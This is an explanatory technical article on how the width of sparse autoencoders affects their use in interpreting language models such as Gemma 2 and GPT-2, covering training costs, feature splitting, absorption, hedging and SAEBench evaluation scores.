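# Choosing sparse autoencoder width for a given interpretability task

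## What the width of a sparse autoencoder is and what it costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can interpret. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow. An SAE's width is the number of parts it may use, which the researcher has to choose before training.

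A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, each layer of the model produces activations, long lists of numbers. Most work on SAEs uses the residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. Much of the research on width uses Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind. Its residual stream has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers, according to the model's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024).

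Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that older techniques such as principal component analysis can't recover all these features because they return at most as many directions as the vector has entries. An SAE learns a larger set of directions, called its dictionary.

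### Encoder, activation function, decoder

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries and $M$ for the width. The SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each of the $M$ rows of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one score, a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ plus a bias. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $M$ columns, each a direction in the model's activation space, and it reconstructs $x$ by adding up the columns with nonzero scores, each scaled by its score. One hidden unit, with its encoder row and decoder column, is called a latent. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which released hundreds of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, uses this term to distinguish the learned directions from the features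 that researchers suppose the model itself has. Earlier papers called both features.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises latent activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the error can increase in exchange for fewer active latents.

The expansion factor is the width divided by $d$. *HalluSAE* (2026), a method for detecting hallucinations, uses 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, where $d$ is 3,584, and describes the dictionary as 36.6 times overcomplete. Widths in the tens and hundreds of thousands are still normal. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026), for example, trains SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on Gemma 2 2B. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and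 colleagues (2024) trained a much wider SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4.

Some latents stop firing during training and never recover, so the nominal width can overstate how many latents a dictionary actually uses. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die, and they cite an earlier Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With these changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their SAE with 16 million latents.

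### How an SAE reaches its sparsity

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. A low L0 means high sparsity. How much control the researcher has over L0 depends on the activation function.

The original design uses a ReLU, which zeroes negative scores and keeps positive ones unchanged, together with an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent activations. The penalty stands in for a count of active latents, which has no useful gradient. It also shrinks every activation towards zero, so the rebuilt vector comes out too small. JumpReLU SAEs avoid this shrinkage by giving each latent a learned threshold. Scores above the threshold pass unchanged, and scores below it become zero. Their loss penalises the number of active latents directly, with an approximate gradient to train the thresholds. In both designs the researcher picks $\lambda$ and finds out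 the resulting L0 only afterwards. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call this a major drawback of the JumpReLU penalty, since hitting a target L0 takes extensive tuning.

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues introduced for language models, keep the $k$ highest scores on each token and zero the rest. This fixes L0 at $k$, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so $k$ is only an average and a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

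A comparison of SAE widths is harder to trust when L0 changes along with width. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, from 768 to 98,304 latents, all with the same sparsity penalty. Reconstruction error fell with each increase in width, from 2.72 to 1.14. But L0 rose from 35.2 at the narrowest width to 43.9 at 12,288 latents, then stayed roughly level. Part of the improvement up to 12,288 latents may therefore come from the extra active latents. Fixing $k$ removes this problem, as does training several SAEs at each width and comparing their curves of error against L0.

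### Why width and L0 are separate choices

A researcher can choose a dictionary's width and the number of latents active per token separately. A dictionary of 16,384 latents can be trained with 20 active or with 200, and so can a dictionary of a million. However, the benefit of extra width depends on how many latents are active. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for reconstruction error on GPT-4 as a function of both numbers, with one part that shrinks as width grows and a floor that remains at any width. Their coefficients imply that each doubling of the width cuts the shrinking part by about 11% when 32 latents are active and by about 14% when 128 are. The formula holds only while the number of active latents, $k$, is small compared with the dimension of the model's activations, $d$, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches $d$.

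*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an SAE as a code for transmitting activations and notes that reaching the same error with fewer active latents typically takes a larger dictionary. But a larger dictionary also increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent, from 14 with 16,384 latents to 20 with 1,048,576. If the latent's value takes another 7 bits, as in one of the paper's examples, the wider dictionary gives a shorter description only when it reduces L0 by more than about 22%.

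Wider dictionaries fairly reliably give better reconstruction at a given L0, but that cannot settle how wide a dictionary should be. In the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited width could have a separate latent for every activation vector the model could ever produce. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with an L0 of 1, but it would explain nothing, because it would only be a list of the vectors it was meant to explain. Gao and colleagues make this point, as do Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs. As width grows toward that limit, broad latents may split into narrower ones or stop activating on cases that narrower ones now cover.

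A poorly chosen L0 can also make an SAE's latents mix features together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) built toy data from known features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18, some latents mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5, every latent mixed features. Nobody knows how many features are active on average in a real language model, so a comparison of widths at one fixed L0 may use a bad L0.

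Researchers also check how much of the model's behaviour survives reconstruction. They replace the activations with the SAE's version, let the model continue, and compute the loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}.$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, $H^{*}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. A score of 1 means the reconstruction does not increase the loss. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some papers replace the activation with its average instead of zeros. This baseline is stricter,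 so scores on the two are not comparable. For example, the 768-latent SAE of Leask and colleagues scores 0.915 against zeros and 0.876 against the average.

### What the extra latents cost

The encoder and the decoder each hold $d \times M$ weights, so an SAE has about $2dM$ weights, plus a negligible number of biases. The counts below are for SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters.

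| Width | Expansion factor | Weights | Share of the model's own parameters | Storage at 32 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 7 | 75 million | 3% | 0.3 GB |
| 65,536 | 28 | 302 million | 12% | 1.2 GB |
| 262,144 | 114 | 1.2 billion | 46% | 4.8 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 455 | 4.8 billion | 185% | 19 GB |

The widest SAE in the table is nearly twice the size of the model it is trained on, and it covers only one layer. Covering the residual stream at all 26 layers with 65,536 latents each would take 7.9 billion weights, three times as many as the model has. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this repetition across layers as a major barrier to wider use of SAEs. The barrier is visible in the SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 latents at every layer but about a million at only three.

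Training computation grows in proportion to width when the amount of text stays the same, as it does in SAEBench, but wide dictionaries probably need more text. With 50 latents active per token, the average latent fires about once in 330 tokens at a width of 16,384 and once in 21,000 at a width of 1,048,576, so it has far fewer examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small, and slightly faster on GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16,384-latent Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 billion tokens and the million-latent ones on 16 billion. The wider SAEs had 64 times the weights and four times the text, so training them took about 256 times the computation. By the GPT-2 exponent, they would have needed twelve times the text. That exponent comes from a different model and a different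 type of SAE, so it doesn't show that they were undertrained, but when a wide dictionary scores worse than a narrow one, too short a training run is one possible cause to rule out.

The training data takes a lot of storage, but the amount depends much less on width because SAEs of every width can train on the same stored activations. Eight billion tokens' worth of activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and all of Gemma Scope took about 20 pebibytes. For its successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

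Running a trained SAE also takes compute and memory. The decoder needs only the columns of the active latents, but the encoder generally has to score all $M$ latents to find which are active. At a width of 1,048,576, that takes roughly 2.4 billion multiplications per token, about as many as Gemma 2 2B itself needs to process the token. Memory can become a limit before compute does. *HalluSAE* uses dictionaries with about 39 billion weights in total across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and its software loads them layer by layer to stay under 40 GB on each graphics card.

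Someone then has to work out what the latents mean, usually by reading passages on which each one fires. At one minute per latent, a person would need about seven working weeks to label 16,384 latents and more than eight years to label a million. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call manual labelling infeasible at that scale and use language models instead. Methods that need less compute keep appearing. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe a latent from its decoder direction alone, but the training data still includes filtered explanations that take a lot of compute to produce.

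Labels may also have to be more exact in a wide dictionary. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every such case and scores highly on a common automatic test, although it is wrong about most uses of the word. They expect such errors to get worse as latents become more specific. *FADE* (2025), a framework for scoring labels, suggests that a slightly inaccurate description that would still activate a latent in a small SAE may fail to activate its latent in a larger one. This is a conjecture to explain some of its scores, and the paper did not test it separately.

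### Three policies

Researchers handle the choice of width in three ways. Some train a single very wide dictionary and use it for every task because, as Gao and colleagues argue, language models learn too many concepts for a small dictionary to hold. Others provide several widths, either as separate SAEs, like the 16k, 65k and 262k versions described in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, or nested inside one another in a Matryoshka SAE. Still others fit the dictionary to a single task or domain, as *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did by training SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on medical questions and answers.

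## What changes in a dictionary as it grows wider

When a researcher doubles an SAE's width, the added latents can represent concepts that the narrower dictionary missed or finer versions of concepts it already covered. Leask and colleagues compared the latents of their GPT-2 small SAEs across widths and found both kinds. If the added latents mostly represented missed concepts, it would make sense to train the widest dictionary the budget allows.

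The eight SAEs were each trained on layer 8 residual stream activations from 300 million tokens of web text. Each activation has 768 entries, and the SAEs' widths range from 1 to 128 times that number.

| Width | Reconstruction error | Reduction from the previous width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | | 35.2 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 18% | 39.5 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 15% | 42.4 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 14% | 43.8 |
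| 12,288 | 1.46 | 10% | 43.9 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 9% | 42.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 9% | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 6% | 43.9 |

The gain from each doubling of width shrinks from 18% to 6%. Short training may explain some of this decline. All eight SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, but the widest would need about 18 times as many as the narrowest, based on the scaling exponent that Gao and colleagues measured on the same model.

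### Stitching latents from one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues used a method they call stitching to find out what the extra latents represent, which the error figures don't show. An SAE's output is a sum over its active latents, so a researcher can take a latent from a larger SAE and add its term to the output of a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. They call it a reconstruction latent if the reconstruction gets worse, because the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice.

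Testing every combination of latents this way would take too much computation, so the paper uses a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its decoder direction has a similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. The researchers chose this threshold after adding latents one at a time and seeing which reduced the error.

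By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) in the second-narrowest SAE are novel compared with the narrowest, which has 768. Only 6% of latents lack a match between two SAEs of equal width, so differences between training runs can't account for most of the 657. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. When the phrase appears, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger one.

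Adding all the novel latents to the 768-latent SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap between the two SAEs. To close the rest, Leask and colleagues also had to exchange the reconstruction latents. They linked latents in the two SAEs whose similarity was above the threshold, then replaced each linked group in the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one. They repeated both steps, adding the novel latents and exchanging the linked groups, through four doublings, from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents increased L0, while exchanging linked groups reduced it on average, giving a sparser description. The effect of the exchanges on error is less clear. The main text reports an average improvement, but an appendix reports that single exchanges generally made the error worse.

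The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but only after the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4. They set the threshold by inspection for each model, so the share of novel latents cannot be compared between models.

### Splitting and composition

The best-known change is feature splitting, in which several more specific latents replace a broad one. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work at Anthropic. A narrow SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a wider SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. If splitting were the only change, a wide dictionary would cover the same concepts as a narrow one in more detail, and a researcher could recover the broad concept by grouping the specific latents.

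However, some latents in the larger SAEs closely matched several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that these larger-SAE latents combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, describes any coloured shape with two active latents. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active latent. The nine-latent dictionary contains no new information and has no separate latents for concepts such as blue and square, but it has a lower sparsity penalty for the same reconstruction. Only a wide SAE has room for many such combinations, because three properties with ten values each need 30 latents if each value has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does.

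To test whether real latents are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used four on average to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in their second-widest dictionary. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The Android operating system latent decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

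The decompositions explain 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions. To check whether they make sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked which of five latent descriptions fitted them best. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is a fairly easy test, since the four wrong options were random latents and a rough idea of the topic would often be enough. The unexplained 45% of the variance may also include content specific to each latent, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists.

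The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly less accurate. This is good evidence that many directions in a wide dictionary are close to sums of directions in a narrow one, but weaker evidence about the language model itself. The model could have a single feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near its directions for scientists and for German things, and a meta-SAE would decompose that feature too.

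### Hedging in narrow dictionaries, absorption in wide ones

Width changes which concepts have latents and also how accurately a latent follows its concept. The errors in narrow dictionaries differ from those in wide ones, and the word "short" can illustrate both. Suppose a model has a general feature for words that start with S and a specific feature for the word "short". The specific feature is active only when the general one is. Let the orthogonal unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the directions of the general and specific features. The activation is $w_1 + w_2$ on "short", which appears with probability $q$, and $w_1$ on other words that start with S, which appear with probability $p$.

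A dictionary that has only one latent for these two features should ideally give it the direction $w_1$ and ignore "short". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that training doesn't produce this. The latent mixes in some of $w_2$, which they call feature hedging. The reason is visible in a simplified SAE without biases, whose encoder and decoder share one direction, $\cos\theta\, w_1 + \sin\theta\, w_2$. Its expected reconstruction error is

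$$p\,\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the error on other words in S, and it grows as the latent tilts towards "short". The second is the error on "short", and it shrinks. At $\theta = 0$ the first term is flat while the second is falling, so a small tilt always reduces the total. The minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. In one of the paper's toy experiments, $p$ was 0.2 and $q$ was 0.05, so the formula gives a latent with about 0.24 times as much of $w_2$ as of $w_1$. The trained latent had a ratio of about a quarter.

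In a language model, a hedged "starts with S" latent would respond more strongly to "short" than to "sand", and adding its direction to the model's activations would also push the model slightly towards the word "short". A stronger sparsity penalty does not fix this, because the latent fires on the same words whether or not it is hedged. Hedging can also happen without a hierarchy. If two features tend to occur together and only one has a latent, that latent can mix in some of the other feature. If they tend to occur together less often than chance, it mixes in a negative amount. In the toy experiments with two correlated but non-hierarchical features, an SAE with a latent for each recovered both correctly.

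When features are hierarchical, though, having enough latents for every feature leads to a different error, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). The interpretable solution for "short" is to activate two latents, one along $w_1$ and one along $w_2$. But the SAE can also point the specific latent along $w_1 + w_2$ and leave the general latent inactive on this word. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly. If decoder directions have length 1, the L1 penalty on "short" is 2 for the interpretable solution and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, for absorption. Absorption also uses one active latent instead of two. Shi and colleagues restate this as a formal result that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

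The "short" example comes from the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59 at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect). It fires on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fires instead. Setting this second latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When the test was repeated after removing only the "starts with S" direction from the latent, the large effect disappeared. So the latent for "short" was supplying the model with the information that the word starts with S.

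The same paper found an ordinary split at layer 0, where one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with an uppercase "L". This does little harm, since a researcher can find both and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks right on most examples. Karvonen and colleagues describe a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of relevant tokens and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who reads only passages where it fires strongly would not see the tokens it misses.

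A specific latent has to exist before it can absorb anything, so absorption should increase with width. *A is for Absorption* found higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs, but the Gemma Scope part of the comparison covers only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The test also covers only first letters, and it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because the model has by then moved the letter information to another token. It probably undercounts absorption, since it registers a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

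*Feature Hedging* measures hedging in real models on the premise that when a new latent learns a concept, the existing latents that had mixed in that concept should lose it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, while a copy without the additions trained on the same text. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. In one trial with a single added latent, the new latent fired on references to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link a page to style sheets and other files.

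Hedging was measured in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. It was much worse at 4,096 latents and below, and no SAE reached zero. Varying L0 between about 5 and 200 affected hedging far less than varying width did. The exact slope with width is harder to trust, because the measure adds 64 latents to each SAE. That enlarges the narrowest dictionary by half but the widest by only a tenth of a percent, so most latents in the widest may have little to do with any of the new ones. The nonzero score at 65,536 latents is more informative, because it means that a dictionary wide enough for absorption can still hedge on other concepts.

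Choosing a narrower SAE reduces absorption but worsens hedging. Matryoshka SAEs face the same trade-off because their inner levels are narrow dictionaries.

### Whether splitting ever stops

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that even if a language model has a fixed number of features, an SAE will generally keep splitting after it has a latent for each one. He studies an idealised problem that keeps the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty but drops the encoder, so each data point can have whichever latent activations give the lowest loss.

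His first result explains both splitting and absorption. In an optimal dictionary, no latent can be active only when another one is. A latent for "labrador" and a latent for "dog" break this condition if both follow their concepts exactly, since every labrador is a dog. The dictionary can satisfy the condition by splitting, which replaces "dog" with latents for separate breeds, or by absorption, which silences "dog" whenever "labrador" fires. Absorption turns "dog" into a latent for the dogs that have no latent of their own. Both patterns follow from the training objective, so neither shows that the model itself lacks a general concept of dogs.

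Dorrell checked the condition on an existing SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. He tested about 14 million ordered pairs, formed from 3,700 sufficiently active latents, and found no violations on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Real SAEs thus seem to satisfy the idealised condition in this respect, but only on data like their training data.

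Dorrell's second result concerns very wide dictionaries. Suppose two latents with different directions are active on the same data point. A single latent pointing straight at that point would reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. With enough latents, the loss is therefore lowest when each data point has its own, with two exceptions. Data points that lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias can share a latent, and points closer to the bias than a distance set by the sparsity penalty need none. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four became active, one for each arm.

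In theory, splitting stops at a width that depends on the data and the penalty as well as on the model's features. If every activation in the 300 million tokens of the GPT-2 experiment had its own direction and lay far enough from the bias, splitting would stop at 300 million latents, about 3,000 times as many as in the widest SAE in that study.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a much earlier plateau in a small network with 64 hidden neurons. The network's three tasks were each to determine whether a set of four bits held an odd or even number of ones, which limited the number of meaningful features by design. They trained SAEs with expansion factors from 0.5 to 16 under several L1 penalties. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 or more, the number of features they measured levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of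 0.01, it kept rising at every width they tried, which they attribute to splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

What levelled off was not a count of latents. Bereska and colleagues computed each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation and took

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}.$$

If 100 latents have equal shares, $F$ is 100. Latents that rarely fire add little to $F$, so a dictionary could keep gaining rare, specific latents as it widens while $F$ barely changes. In a language model, those may be the very latents a researcher is looking for. It is also unclear whether stronger sparsity pressure reduces splitting in general. On the first-letter task, *A is for Absorption* found more splitting in SAEs with higher sparsity. The two papers used different models and definitions of a split, and neither explains the other's result.

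Trained dictionaries also differ from optimal ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built data from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, some of them in hierarchical pairs, and trained SAEs with 128, 256 and 512 latents. Across 200 main runs and 3,300 that used less compute, no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the paper's criterion for merging two features. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but in the main runs the codes were roughly 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Splits appeared only at 512 latents. In the main runs, which tried that width at one setting, the share of features with a closely matching latent rose from 0.1% at 256 latents to 3.6% at 512.

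Plascencia's runs were a hard case because about eight features were active at once when no features were paired, and the SAEs used plain ReLU with no method for reviving dead latents. *A is for Absorption* reports perfect recovery with the same general type of SAE on four independent features in 50 dimensions. Still, Plascencia's results are a reason not to treat Dorrell's limit as a prediction of what any particular training run will produce.

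### The argument that no width is canonical

Leask and colleagues argue from their findings that no width would reveal the model's true list of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down into simpler ones). Their stitching experiments show that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, and the meta-SAE indicates that the latents of a large SAE often aren't atomic. Widening the dictionary therefore makes it more complete but less atomic, and they conclude that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task.

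The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. Novel latents appeared at each doubling examined, and the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. The evidence against atomicity comes from decomposing one dictionary, which left nearly half the variance unexplained. However, Dorrell's analysis gives an independent reason to expect non-atomic latents, because it derives the preference for specific latents from the loss itself. Given the hedging results, the broad latents of a narrow SAE may also be blends, and so no more atomic than the combinations in a wide one.

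Even if no width is canonical, a researcher could train a single very wide dictionary, then group or decompose its latents for each task. The meta-SAE is a crude version of that approach. To show that width should depend on the task, one needs evidence that different tasks do best at different widths. The paper has only a little, in an appendix. When a classifier could use just one latent, the effect of width on its accuracy varied across eight datasets. In a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, on two datasets, wider SAEs generally did worse, though not with every increase in width.

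Leask and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They studied two small language models, and their SAEs were all smaller than those Anthropic had already trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, so they cannot say whether novel latents become rare in SAEs with millions of latents. They also state that their methods don't identify a canonical set of units or the right dictionary size for a given task. Their advice to try several widths is reasonable when the best width isn't known in advance, but following it requires a way to score each width on the task itself.

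## The same dictionaries scored on eight measures: SAEBench

To compare widths on a task, a researcher needs dictionaries that differ in little besides width, and scores that measure more than reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues built both for SAEBench, training more than 200 SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and scoring them on eight measures.

Five of the seven SAE designs are the ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs introduced above. The other two are Gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and P-anneal SAEs, which change the form of the sparsity penalty during training. For each design and width, the researchers targeted L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. Designs with a sparsity penalty don't hit these targets exactly,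 so the actual L0 values range from 20 to about 1,000. The researchers trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size.

Karvonen and colleagues also scored Gemma Scope SAEs with up to about a million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs extend the range of widths, but they all use the JumpReLU design and were trained on much more text.

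### What the measures test

Loss recovered is the measure defined earlier, with zeros as the baseline. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent using passages that activate it. A model then receives this description and 14 passages, ten of them random, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions across 1,000 latents that aren't dead.

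Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can use one or a few latents to detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography. Unlearning measures whether suppressing some latents makes the model fail questions on dangerous biology while it still answers questions on other subjects.

The absorption measure adapts the first-letter test from *A is for Absorption*. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier to find the direction in the model's activations that represents, say, "starts with S", and identify the SAE's main latents for that letter. They then look for words on which the main latents supply less of this direction than the activation contains. On such a word the score is

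$$\frac{A}{A + M},$$

where $M$ is the amount of the direction that the main latents supply and $A$ is the amount that other latents supply. If the main latents supply three units and the others one, the score is 0.25. Unlike the original test, this version also counts partial absorption and works at every layer. By default, any other active latent that points even slightly along the direction adds to $A$, so the score may include some chance overlap. This should matter less when the compared SAEs have the same L0, because they then have equally many active latents per token.

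The remaining three measures test whether different concepts have separate latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers take biographies of professors and nurses, keep only the male professors and the female nurses, and train a classifier to tell the professions apart. It learns to rely partly on gender. They then find the latents that matter most for recognising gender, set them to zero, and test the profession classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

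$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the score is 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends SCR to several classes. For example, the researchers train a classifier for each of five professions, then zero the latents that matter most for classifying one profession. The score is the accuracy lost on that profession minus the average accuracy lost on the other four. Both SCR and TPP zero a fixed number of latents, 20 in the main results.

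RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, it copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. A short training run selects which latents to copy. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it leaves other facts alone.

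### Scores at different widths

As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss-recovered and automated interpretability scores generally rose in all seven designs. Absorption got worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores fell in most designs but generally rose in Matryoshka SAEs, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to their nested levels. These trends continued up to a million latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs for both models, with reconstruction and interpretability scores improving and absorption, SCR and TPP getting worse.

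Differences in training could distort either set of results. The SAEBench SAEs all trained on the same amount of text, so the wider ones had fewer examples per latent. In Gemma Scope, the widest SAEs trained on more text than the narrow ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption increases with training time, so longer training may explain part of the extra absorption in the widest Gemma Scope SAEs, but it can't explain the increase in the SAEBench suite.

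Dead latents can hide the effect of width. In the first SAEBench results, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe a high share of dead latents caused the earlier result. A comparison of widths should therefore report how many latents are alive.

The rise in automated interpretability scores is weaker evidence for wide dictionaries than it appears. The test scores one latent at a time, so a dictionary that splits a concept into 50 latents can score well if each one is easy to describe. The score also depends only partly on what the language model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly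 better on automated interpretability.

### Removing a fixed number of latents

Zeroing 20 latents changes 0.12% of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but only 0.03% of one with 65,536. The wider SAE might therefore get a lower SCR score only because the test changes less of it. Karvonen and colleagues gave this explanation in December 2024, then tested it for the later paper by removing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 latents. SCR still fell from 16,000 to 65,000 latents in most designs. The exceptions were Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs, which had the highest and lowest scores overall, respectively.

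This test doesn't fully answer the objection. At each setting, the researchers removed the same number of latents from both dictionaries, so the share removed from the wider one was always a quarter of the share removed from the narrower one. To equalise the shares, they would have had to compare, for example, removing 20 latents from the narrow SAE with removing 80 from the wide one.

But the share of latents removed matters little in itself, because zeroing a latent has no effect on text where it is inactive. The score depends on whether the removed latents include most of the ones that carry the unwanted concept. Suppose gender occupies 15 latents in a narrow dictionary and 60 in a wide one. Removing 20 could then eliminate gender from the narrow SAE's output but not from the wide one's. The wide SAE's lower score would then reflect feature splitting, which is a drawback for some users.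 SCR automates a procedure in which a person reads the candidate latents and chooses which to remove, and reading hundreds of them is tedious.

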